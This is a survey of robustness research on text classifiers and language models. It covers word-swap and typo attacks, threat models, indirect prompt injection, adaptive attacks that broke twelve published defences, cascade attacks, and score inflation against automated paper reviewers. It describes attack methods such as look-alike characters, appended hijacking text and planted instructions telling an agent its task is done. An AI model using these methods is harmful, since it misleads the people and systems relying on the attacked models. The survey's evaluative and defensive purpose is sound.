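| Spam | SpamAssassin | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
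| Spam | Enron | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Hate speech | HSOL | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |
| Toxic comments | Jigsaw2018 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 64.2% |
| Fake reviews | Amazon-LB | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
| Fake reviews | CGFake | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

The objection is well supported for hate speech and toxic comments. Annotators scored from 0 to 2 how well the altered messages preserved the harmful meaning. ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. A misspelt insult keeps its meaning, which replacing the words tends to destroy. A test that required natural wording would exclude ROCKET, which was the best of these three attacks at both fooling the model and preserving the message.

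Almost every attack on spam detection failed, whether or not the changes had to be subtle. Chen and colleagues tested only one type of model, which labelled over 99% of the original emails correctly. Their attacks all altered existing messages, but a spammer can write a new one, so the result is weak evidence of how safe a spam filter is.

Fake reviews are the hardest case to judge because readers can't reliably tell the correct label from the words. Amazon-LB labels whether a review was verified, and CGFake labels whether a computer generated it. Asking readers for the label, as the sentiment studies did, would therefore not show whether an edit was valid. ROCKET and BERT-Attack both did well on fake reviews, but BERT-Attack scored only 0.45 for preserved meaning, compared with 1.78 for ROCKET.

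A fake review also has to convince the people who read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered text poses little threat if readers notice something wrong, while Chen and colleagues start from the opposite view. The two positions are compatible if they concern different attackers, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the threat model. A rival who wants a damaging review on the shop's product page needs customers to believe it, so garbled wording would defeat the purpose, but someone who only wants to get an insult onto the page can spell it however they like.

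## Does a robustness score predict how a model handles the text people really type?

Most people who write to the shop aren't trying to fool its classifier, but they make typing errors, use slang and ask about products that no film review mentions. The shop needs to know how often the classifier will mislabel their messages. A robustness score seems relevant, because a model that withstands a deliberate search for failures should also cope with ordinary carelessness.

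Yang and colleagues started from the opposite puzzle, a model that fails when an attack searches for damaging word changes but still handles noisy text. Their attack fooled BERT on about nine in ten IMDB reviews by changing an average of 4.5 words, yet BERT labelled most random rewordings correctly.

### Rare failures, and how a search finds them

To describe the typical case, Yang and colleagues use the share of the perturbation set that the model labels correctly:

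$$PR(x) = \frac{|\{x' \in P(x) : F(x') = y\}|}{|P(x)|}.$$

Robust accuracy counts only the test inputs for which PR is exactly 1.

Nobody can count the correct labels among 10<sup>31</sup> versions, so they estimate PR from a random sample, using the rule from the first section, N > ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε and δ both set to 0.05, this gives

$$N > \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0025} \approx 737.8,$$

so 738 random versions put the estimate within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The size of the perturbation set does not appear in the rule, and a long review needs no more samples than a short one. The price is a coarse estimate. A margin of five points cannot separate a review with no failures from one where 4% of the versions fail, and rarer failures need other methods, which a later section covers.

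A search can find failures that random sampling would rarely hit. Suppose a review has 50 replaceable words with five options each, counting the original word. Four particular swaps together flip the label, and the other words make no difference. A random version contains all four swaps with probability (1/5)<sup>4</sup>, or one in 625, so PR is 0.9984. If each swap lowers the model's confidence a little, a program like TextFooler can find them one at a time in 67 queries: one for the original text, 50 to rank the words and four for each of the four words. If the failure needed ten swaps, the search would take 91 queries, while a random draw would succeed about once in ten million tries.

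Yang and colleagues exhaustively checked word swaps in a sample of IMDB reviews. No single swap could change BERT's label for 87.3% of the reviews, but that share fell to 61.5% when they allowed three swaps. Most failures on long reviews seem to need a combination of words that a customer is unlikely to type by chance.

The two kinds of score can also rank models differently. Yang and colleagues compared BERT with an older recurrent network on two collections of film reviews and on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

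| Dataset | Model | Attack success rate | Texts that no single swap can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Recurrent network | 74.4% | 64.0% |
| MR | BERT | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| IMDB | Recurrent network | 98.9% | 84.4% |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.9% | 87.3% |
| SNLI | Recurrent network | 76.4% | 43.1% |
| SNLI | BERT | 84.5% | 28.6% |

BERT does better than the recurrent network in both columns on the film reviews, but worse in both on SNLI. Yet BERT had the better PR scores on all three datasets and was more accurate on unaltered SNLI sentences (90.5% against 84.4%). Someone choosing a model for SNLI would pick the recurrent network based on the worst-case figures, but BERT based on the PR scores or the accuracy on unaltered sentences.

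Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are "usually robust to word substitutions in a non-adversarial environment". This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that people choose among synonyms roughly at random. Real customers choose words out of habit, so if a classifier tends to misclassify messages containing a word that is common in one region or age group, that word will appear in many of the messages it receives from that group.

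Random rewordings are also unusual texts. There are far more ways to swap fifty words than five, so nearly every random version of a long review changes close to a quarter of its words, which is the limit. BERT still labels most of these versions correctly, but few customers write anything like them.

### Why neither score bounds accuracy on real messages

Both scores describe texts inside the perturbation sets of the test reviews. Let q be the share of the shop's incoming messages that belong to one of those sets, A<sub>in</sub> the model's accuracy on them and A<sub>out</sub> its accuracy on everything else. The accuracy the shop cares about is

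$$A = q\,A_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{out}}.$$

The tests say nothing about A<sub>out</sub>, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so

$$q\,A_{\text{in}} \;\le\; A \;\le\; q\,A_{\text{in}} + (1-q).$$

If one message in a hundred were a rewording of a test review, and the model handled all of those correctly, its overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The real share of such messages, q, is probably far below one in a hundred, since a new complaint about a blender is almost never a rewording of an old film review. A certificate has the same limit, because it covers the same sets of rewordings.

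A<sub>out</sub> is unlikely to be zero, because a model that labels test reviews well will usually do well on similar texts. But this depends on how closely the messages resemble the test reviews, which a robustness score does not measure. Lists of synonyms for "terrible" do not include "terible". The lists mostly leave out dialect, new topics and unfamiliar phrasing too, so researchers have to test those separately.

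### Edited reviews and other review sites

A synonym test checks only whether a classifier changes its answer when it should not, so it misses a classifier that keeps its answer when it should change it. A program that labelled every message as negative would score as perfectly robust on complaints, however they were worded.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tested for this second mistake. Researchers who knew the datasets well edited test examples by hand, usually to change the correct label, without checking how any model would respond. They turned one disappointed IMDB review into an enthusiastic one by changing the "promising" premise to "perfect" and the "copious" gags to "hilarious", along with a few other changes.

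BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original IMDB test reviews and 84.2% on 488 versions edited to have the opposite meaning. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to understand. BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. These figures imply that it got both wrong in almost none, so in about a fifth of the pairs it must have given both reviews the same label.

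Gardner and colleagues caution that a good result on such a test would prove little, since the editors can cover only a few of the texts similar to each review. A bad result is more informative, and BERT's was fairly bad. Newer models have improved, and Gupta and colleagues recorded 95.7% in 2023.

Testing a classifier on text from another website can lower its accuracy as much as these edits do. Li, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis*, trained a classifier on IMDB and tested it on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences behind SST-2. Accuracy fell from 83.60% on IMDB to 73.64% on Rotten Tomatoes. Both collections contain English opinions about films, with the neutral ones removed, so the shop's messages would differ more from the training data than the Rotten Tomatoes sentences did.

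This Stanford course project is modest evidence. To save time, the students kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only a smaller network on top. They also tried a training method meant to prepare the classifier for shifts in the data. Across 20 settings, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes ranged from 69.34% to 82.45% with no clear pattern, and they ran each setting only once. Picking the best of the 20 after seeing the test results would exaggerate the benefit.

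Gupta and colleagues found pairs of collections on which at least one model lost no more than three points, so a ten-point loss is not inevitable. But the messages customers send to a shop may not resemble any of those collections.

### Typing errors

Typing errors are easier to simulate than a new topic, but the simulation has to resemble how people type. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that simulates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks a word, favouring longer ones, and then a position in it, favouring the middle and the end. There it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It leaves numbers alone so that a typo cannot change the correct answer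 to a maths problem.

On average, English readers thought 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo looked natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that made the same four errors without regard to the keyboard. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did no better than the cruder program.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 openly available models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. They added typos to the test material but not to the instructions, at rates of 10, 40 and 70 per hundred words. A hurried customer might make 10 typos per hundred words, but 70 is hard to imagine in a real message.

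The damage from typos depended heavily on the task. When Alibaba's Qwen models judged whether one sentence followed from another, ten typos per hundred words made almost no difference. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at 40 typos per hundred words. The study did not test sentiment classification, but labelling a complaint is probably closer to the first task, since one legible word such as "awful" can be enough to identify it.

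It also depended on the language. The table shows what share of its original score each model family lost at ten typos per hundred words, averaged over the tasks.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | gained 0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
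| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

English was the most robust language for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost less in French, German, Russian and Arabic. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in describing English as consistently the most robust. OLMo's small loss in Bengali doesn't show that it is robust there, because its score was only 20.3 before anyone added a typo. Despite these exceptions, a shop with customers in several countries that tested only in English could miss a loss several times as large in Hindi or Bengali.

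The way researchers produce typos can matter as much as how many they add. With 40 errors per hundred words, one Gemma model solved 42.7% of the maths problems when the errors came from MulTypo, 36.2% when they came from real edits in Wikipedia's history, and 26.0% when they were generated without regard to keyboard layout. A test with unrealistic typos would have made the model look much more fragile. It is less clear which of the other two figures is closer to the truth, because real people made the Wikipedia edits, but some edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which is not a typing error.

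Larger models' scores tended to drop less. At ten typos per hundred words, the drop was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest, though the Qwen models showed no such trend. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust to typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

MulTypo does not cover languages such as Chinese, where people type the sound of a word and software converts it into characters. Japanese is typed in a similar way, and the conversion can turn a small typo into a large error. For example, someone who wants the word for "participation" types "sanka", but if they swap the last two letters, the software converts "sanak" into meaningless characters.

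In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated five kinds of error in 384 multiple-choice questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

| Error in the question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | "participation" becomes nonsense | 56.2% |
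| One wrong key | "place on" becomes an unrelated phrase | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "participation" becomes "oxidation" | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" becomes a mixture of scripts | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of letters and digits | "AI" in wider characters | 61.0% |

The wrong words mattered surprisingly little. One question about game consoles as of 2024 had the word for "original sin" in place of the word for "currently", and the model still chose the right answer. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually supplies enough context.

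Some questions may also have stayed the same, which would pull the averages towards no effect. The program could insert a wrong word only where the question contained a word from a prepared list, and the last two errors need Latin letters or digits. On the commonsense questions, one of the models scored exactly 93.8% without errors and with each of these three types of error.

The two keyboard slips lowered accuracy substantially, especially on those commonsense questions. Typing two keys out of order cut average accuracy from 84.7% to 73.8% on the commonsense questions and from 56.3% to 53.8% on questions about academic subjects. Accuracy fell more on the easier test, perhaps because a short everyday question leaves less context once one word has become nonsense. Even the strongest model lost about five points across the three tests.

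### Tone and style in patients' messages

The tone of a message can change a model's answer even when the message is legible. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied this in medicine, where language models may help decide how urgently a patient needs care. They changed non-clinical features of patients' messages, such as typos and tone, and compared the models' recommendations.

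Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that the changes in style led to 7–9% more recommendations that patients manage the problem themselves instead of seeking care. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect, according to *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* (2025). Errors were about 7% more common when the patient was a woman, and the models told women to stay at home more often than men, even after the researchers removed every explicit sign of gender.

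Follow-up research by the same group, still under review when the 2025 article appeared, found that the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human doctors. This is evidence against the objection that tone is information and that a doctor might also read a dramatic message differently from a calm one.

These errors lean in one direction, which a robustness score would not show. A score that counts changed answers gives a needless appointment and a missed emergency the same weight, and an average over all patients obscures a loss that falls mainly on some of them. The shop has a milder version of this problem, because if slang pushes complaints towards "positive", it will publish the angriest customers' messages without anyone reading them first.

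Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test such models on medical exam questions and then use them for quite different tasks. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes another study in which subtle changes to a description sharply altered chatbots' medical answers, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Are newer models steadier?

The best recent evidence on this comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study that collected 544 prompts most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image but keep the task equally hard. The correct answer may change between variants, so a model cannot pass by repeating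 the same answer.

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers picked from them are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Even one wrong answer in six tries reduces a prompt's figure to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the figures for the four prompts gives the family's score, which estimates how often the model would get all 16 answers right.

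The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors cluster on a few prompts.

When one of the 12 best models made errors within a family, they were usually confined to one of the four prompts. This was true of between 61% and 85% of the families with any error, depending on the model, and the model answered the other three prompts correctly every time. This resembles the isolated failures around IMDB reviews, except that here nobody searched for a particular model's weak spot. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that some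 variants are harder in a way that the human reviewers did not notice.

Only part of this evidence is about text. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. On the 57 families without images, the nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97%. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved a familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. The edited film reviews exposed the first of these weaknesses in BERT.

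Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions, and its failure rates can't be taken as rates for ordinary messages. The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on a single try, but they never saw the variants or answered a prompt more than once.

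The newer models are steadier than their immediate predecessors. The family score rose from 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and Google's Gemini Flash rose from 44.7% in version 3.6 to 56.8% in version 3.8. These scores include the prompts with images.

The evidence on typing errors is much less complete. Neither typing study tested a model with more than 20 billion parameters, and the trend within the Gemma family is only weak evidence about far larger models. GPT-4o lost accuracy on maths problems with typos in the 2026 test mentioned earlier, but it is an old model, and current models may well do better. There is less reason to assume that they do in languages such as Bengali, where even the bigger Qwen models lost accuracy on hard maths problems.

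A model's robustness also depends on how long it reasons before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at its lowest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the families that involve arithmetic and following rules, while Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed. A business that labels thousands of messages a day has good reason to choose a cheap, fast setting, and a score measured at a slower setting may not apply there.

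## Which attackers do benchmark attacks leave out?

Unlike ordinary customers, the rival seller is trying to fool the shop's classifier. Researchers use word-swap programs such as TextFooler to stand in for people like the rival, but these programs differ from the rival in their purpose, the information available to them and how they access the model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has at least six parts: the attacker's goal, their knowledge, their access, the changes they may make, the number of tries they get, and the channel through which their text reaches the model. The table compares TextFooler with three people who might attack a system built on a language model.

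| Part | TextFooler on a sentiment dataset | Rival seller | Author whose paper a model reviews | Someone who plants instructions on a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A damaging review that passes as positive | A higher score | An action the user didn't request |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the defences | Perhaps a guess at the model | Perhaps a guess at the model | Perhaps the product and its published defences |
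| Access | Confidence scores | Whether the review appears at once | A copy of the model to practise on | The same product, as a customer |
| Permitted changes | Near-synonyms | Anything customers will believe | Edits that experts will accept | Any text on the page |
| Tries | Often over 1,000 per review | A few per account | One submission after any amount of practice | One per visit, with many visitors |
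| Channel | The review | The review | A document that a reviewer gives the model | Material that the model fetches |

An attacker's knowledge covers the model and its defences, while their access is what they can run or observe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access, in which the attacker can inspect the whole model, see its confidence scores, or see only its final output.

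If each of the six parts had just three options, there would be 729 combinations, and a word-swap benchmark would cover one of them.

### Changes outside a synonym list

Attacks that draw on synonym lists keep the number and order of words fixed, but an attacker who can type freely has no reason to do that. They could also replace a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same on screen but reaches the model as a different symbol. Readers would accept the altered text because they would see no change, yet no synonym list contains the new spelling.

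Allowing added text makes the perturbation set grow very quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> ways to add ten words to the end of a review. Jia and colleagues counted far fewer versions, a median of 10<sup>31</sup>, for word swaps across a whole IMDB review. Most of the additions are nonsense, but they leave the original complaint in place. Deletions give far fewer versions but may remove the words that made the review a complaint.

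An attacker who writes a completely new message has no original to alter, so robust accuracy can't describe this attack at all.

A fixed list of prompts cannot imitate an attacker who chooses each message after seeing the model's last answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts and for jailbreaks that develop over several turns.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't talk to the model but puts an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The usual target is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that an agent can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the user's request, but that refusal doesn't solve this problem. The user's request is innocent, and the agent needs the rest of the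 document to complete it. A test therefore has to check both whether the agent obeyed the planted instruction and whether it finished the user's task.

### What repeated tries do to a score

A test that makes each attack once can make a risk look negligible. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails once in 200 tries would score 99.5% on such a test. Over 500 tries, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%, and 139 tries are enough for an even chance.

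The result depends heavily on assuming that the tries are independent. Suppose an attack always works on one target in 200 and never works on the other 199. The score is still 99.5%, but 500 tries against one randomly chosen target have only a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker who can choose among all 200 targets, though, will find the weak one. For someone who repeats an attack on one target, the true chance probably lies between 0.5% and the formula's result. Someone who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

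### An author and an automated reviewer

Some experts who review papers for scientific conferences get help from language models. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an author could raise a model's scores with small edits to a paper. They used 523 papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, most of them for qualities such as clarity and originality.

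Five attack programs edited passages that the model had echoed in its review of the original paper. TextFooler and BERT-Attack swapped words, two programs altered characters or punctuation, and StyleAdv rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible. An attack succeeded if the sum of the eight scores rose by at least one point.

Success rates ranged from 71% to 92%, depending on the program and the model, with an average of 25 to 69 queries per paper. The total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points out of 80, or roughly half a point per score.

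Repeated tries may account for much of these rates. The models ran at a setting that allows some random variation, so the same paper could get a different total each time. Suppose a model gave an unaltered paper a total at least one point higher in one rerun out of 20. The best of 50 reruns would then count as a success 92% of the time. Lin and colleagues report no control experiment in which a program resubmits the original paper. Their statistical test can't rule out chance either, because it compares the first score with one that the program selected for being high.

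The pattern of results adds to this doubt. Biblical prose worked on 82% to 92% of the papers, about as often as subtle word swaps, which would be surprising if the wording were responsible. The author would care whether a gain came from the wording or from a lucky run, because a lucky gain would probably vanish when the reviewer ran the model again.

Lin and colleagues also asked 31 graduate students to spot the altered papers. When the students compared a clean paper with one altered by BERT-Attack, 72% of their answers were "can't distinguish", and the remaining guesses were right half the time. When told that a paper had been altered, they found the altered paragraph in 8% of cases if BERT-Attack had made the edits and in 96% if a program had introduced spelling errors. But an edit that is hard to spot may still change the meaning. In one example, BERT-Attack replaced "implicit relation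 discovery" with "explicit relation discovery", which changes what the paper claims to do.

The experiment gives the author the reviewer's exact model and prompt, which real authors would have to guess. But unlike the shop's rival, real authors can practise on their own copy of the model as often as they like and submit the paper once, so the conference would see nothing unusual.

### Attacks on several models at once

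A shop that wants to save money might use a cascade, which sends each review to a small model first and uses an expensive one only for difficult cases. After the small model answers, a decision module (usually another small model) either accepts the answer or passes the review to the expensive model.

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades by adding text to the end of each input. The text was meant to make the small model answer wrongly and the decision module accept the wrong answer. They tested the attack on nine datasets, including IMDB.

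For a cascade of two models, let s be the share of inputs on which it stops at the small model, and let e<sub>small</sub> and e<sub>strong</sub> be the two models' error rates on those inputs. Then

$$\text{cascade's error} - \text{strong model's error} = s\,(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{strong}}).$$

The cascade's answers can differ from its strong model's only where it stops early, because it uses the strong model everywhere else. An attacker can make the cascade worse than its strong model by increasing s or by widening the gap between the two models' error rates.

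The table shows the accuracy of four cascades and of their strong models on the same texts. Sun and colleagues optimised the attack directly against the first cascade. They then used the resulting text unchanged against three cascades whose models they could reach only through an online service.

| Cascade | Cascade, before | Cascade, after | Strong model alone, before | Strong model alone, after |
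|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, attacked directly | 78.0% | 21.0% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Online models, first pair | 93.5% | 76.0% | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| Online models, second pair | 94.0% | 74.5% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Online models, third pair | 91.0% | 75.5% | 92.0% | 89.0% |

In the first cascade, the decision module made the right choice for 86.5% of the inputs before the attack and 18% after it. The paper's headline loss of "up to 84.6%" is relative to the original accuracy. Measured the same way, the fall of 57 percentage points from 78% to 21% is a 73% loss.

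Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade is generally more vulnerable than its strongest model. The figures show that a strong final model doesn't protect the system, but the comparison favors the strong model because the attack never targeted it. An attacker who faced only that model would target it directly and might reduce its accuracy below 63%. Their argument also depends on the strong model doing at least as well as the small one on the inputs where the cascade stops early. That wasn't true of the first cascade, which was slightly more accurate than its strong model before the attack.

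An attacker may also want to waste the defender's money. In another version of the attack, the added text made the decision module pass more inputs to the expensive model, which raised the cost by up to 149%. A benchmark that counts only wrong labels would miss this attack whenever the final label was correct.

Sun and colleagues also tried filters that remove suspicious text. On news headlines, the most aggressive filter stopped 79% of the attacks on accuracy but wrongly flagged 45.5% of ordinary inputs. The 79% may overstate the filter's protection, because the researchers made the attack before adding the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for text that passes it.

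### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers use "adaptive" both for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence and for attacks that adjust to the model's replies. He and colleagues call the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". TextFooler is iterative-adaptive because it uses the model's confidence to choose its next word swap, but it is not defense-adaptive because it runs the same search whatever the defence.

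Attackers can look for weaknesses in a defence only after the defender publishes or installs it. If the defender tests it only against older attacks, as Wang and Lin did with TTSO++, a good score may just mean that the defence blocks those attacks.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to further training on known attacks. The researchers used four general methods of attack, three automated and one human, and chose the one that seemed most likely to work against each defence. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

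The attacks broke all 12 defences fully or substantially, with success rates above 90% for most. The papers that proposed these defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks against the first of these and 178 against the second.

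The study shows that the original scores were far too optimistic, but not how hard the defences are to break in practice, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a group of rented processors can beat it in a day. That standard makes sense for a bank, but the shop may be safe enough with a defence that forces a rival to spend a day of computing on each fake review. The success rates don't measure how much computing an attack would need. They also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, since the researchers mostly kept each original paper's own test.

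### Thousands of copies of one attack

Companies often attack their own models before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and then train the models to resist the attacks that worked. Many of those attacks may be the same attack in different words, so a large collection may prepare a model less well than its size suggests.

He et al. compared two automated red-teaming programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each program attacked two small models on 560 agent tasks and saved the prompt injections that worked. The researchers then trained the models on each collection, either by having them imitate correct actions or by rewarding them for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They then tried three new attacks on 40 different tasks and recorded how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

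| Model and training | Attacks saved by RL-Hammer | Attacks saved by PISmith | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

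*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but notes that the test was small. Only the first row shows a large difference, and the other three differ by one or two tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence that more attacks make a model weaker, but much better evidence that the number of attacks is a poor guide to the strength of the defence, because 2,850 extra attacks gave Qwen3-4B no clear benefit.

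He and colleagues blame repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could satisfy these features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

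To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each saved attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies and had a model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from another source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own program, which is rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60. The grades support their explanation, but they depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as the same strategy.

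Models trained with the full PIPETTE method resisted almost all fixed attacks. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The rate for typical tasks may be lower because, as Zorz points out, the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. On the other hand, Nasr and colleagues would recommend attacks built specifically to beat PIPETTE, but the rewriting attacks were general search programs, even though He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence.

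### The laboratories' own scores

OpenAI publishes prompt-injection scores in its models' safety reports, or system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, contains the scores for those two models. A report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives Sol 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on a test of whether the model keeps to its higher-priority instructions. On indirect prompt injection, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80%.

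The card for the previous generation, GPT-5.6, shows most clearly what such percentages count. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a direct attack is a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect attack hides instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool. The percentages are shares of attempted attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attacker will break into a real product, which also depends on how often people attack it and what the model can do there.

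If OpenAI counted the GPT-6 results in the same way, 2.87% of the indirect attacks on Sol worked. If tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 24 indirect attacks on Sol, or 17 on Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, with a 0.01% success rate, would take almost 7,000 tries to reach the same chance. These estimates are rough because the failures may be concentrated in a few test environments.

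The scores for the two generations also don't show steady progress. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. If the tests are comparable, Sol improved and Luna got worse. They may not be, since OpenAI could have changed the environments or GPT-Red, the automated attacker it used for both generations. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so a model may do better against GPT-Red than against an attacker that uses different methods.

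OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for repeated tries by reporting results for several attack budgets. Both GPT-6 models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. However, OpenAI's system cards date quickly. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than six weeks after the GPT-6 update.

### Are language models harder to secure than image classifiers?

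Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the study of attacks on language models is in a worse state than the earlier study of attacks on images. The usual image test lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8/255 of its full range:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Rando and colleagues say that problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

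The claim about definitions is strongest for jailbreaks, because there is no formal rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful and no natural limit on the prompt. Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the image can change, since replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. But a chatbot should never give harmful instructions, so any prompt is a fair test.

The claim is weaker for other tasks. A program can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, and the shop's classifier has a fixed list of labels. A rule such as "never send customer data to a stranger" also avoids the problem of deciding whether an altered text keeps its meaning. The image test is clear because it considers only a very narrow kind of attacker. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Text tests that allow only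 swaps from a synonym list are equally clear, and they also leave out most attackers.

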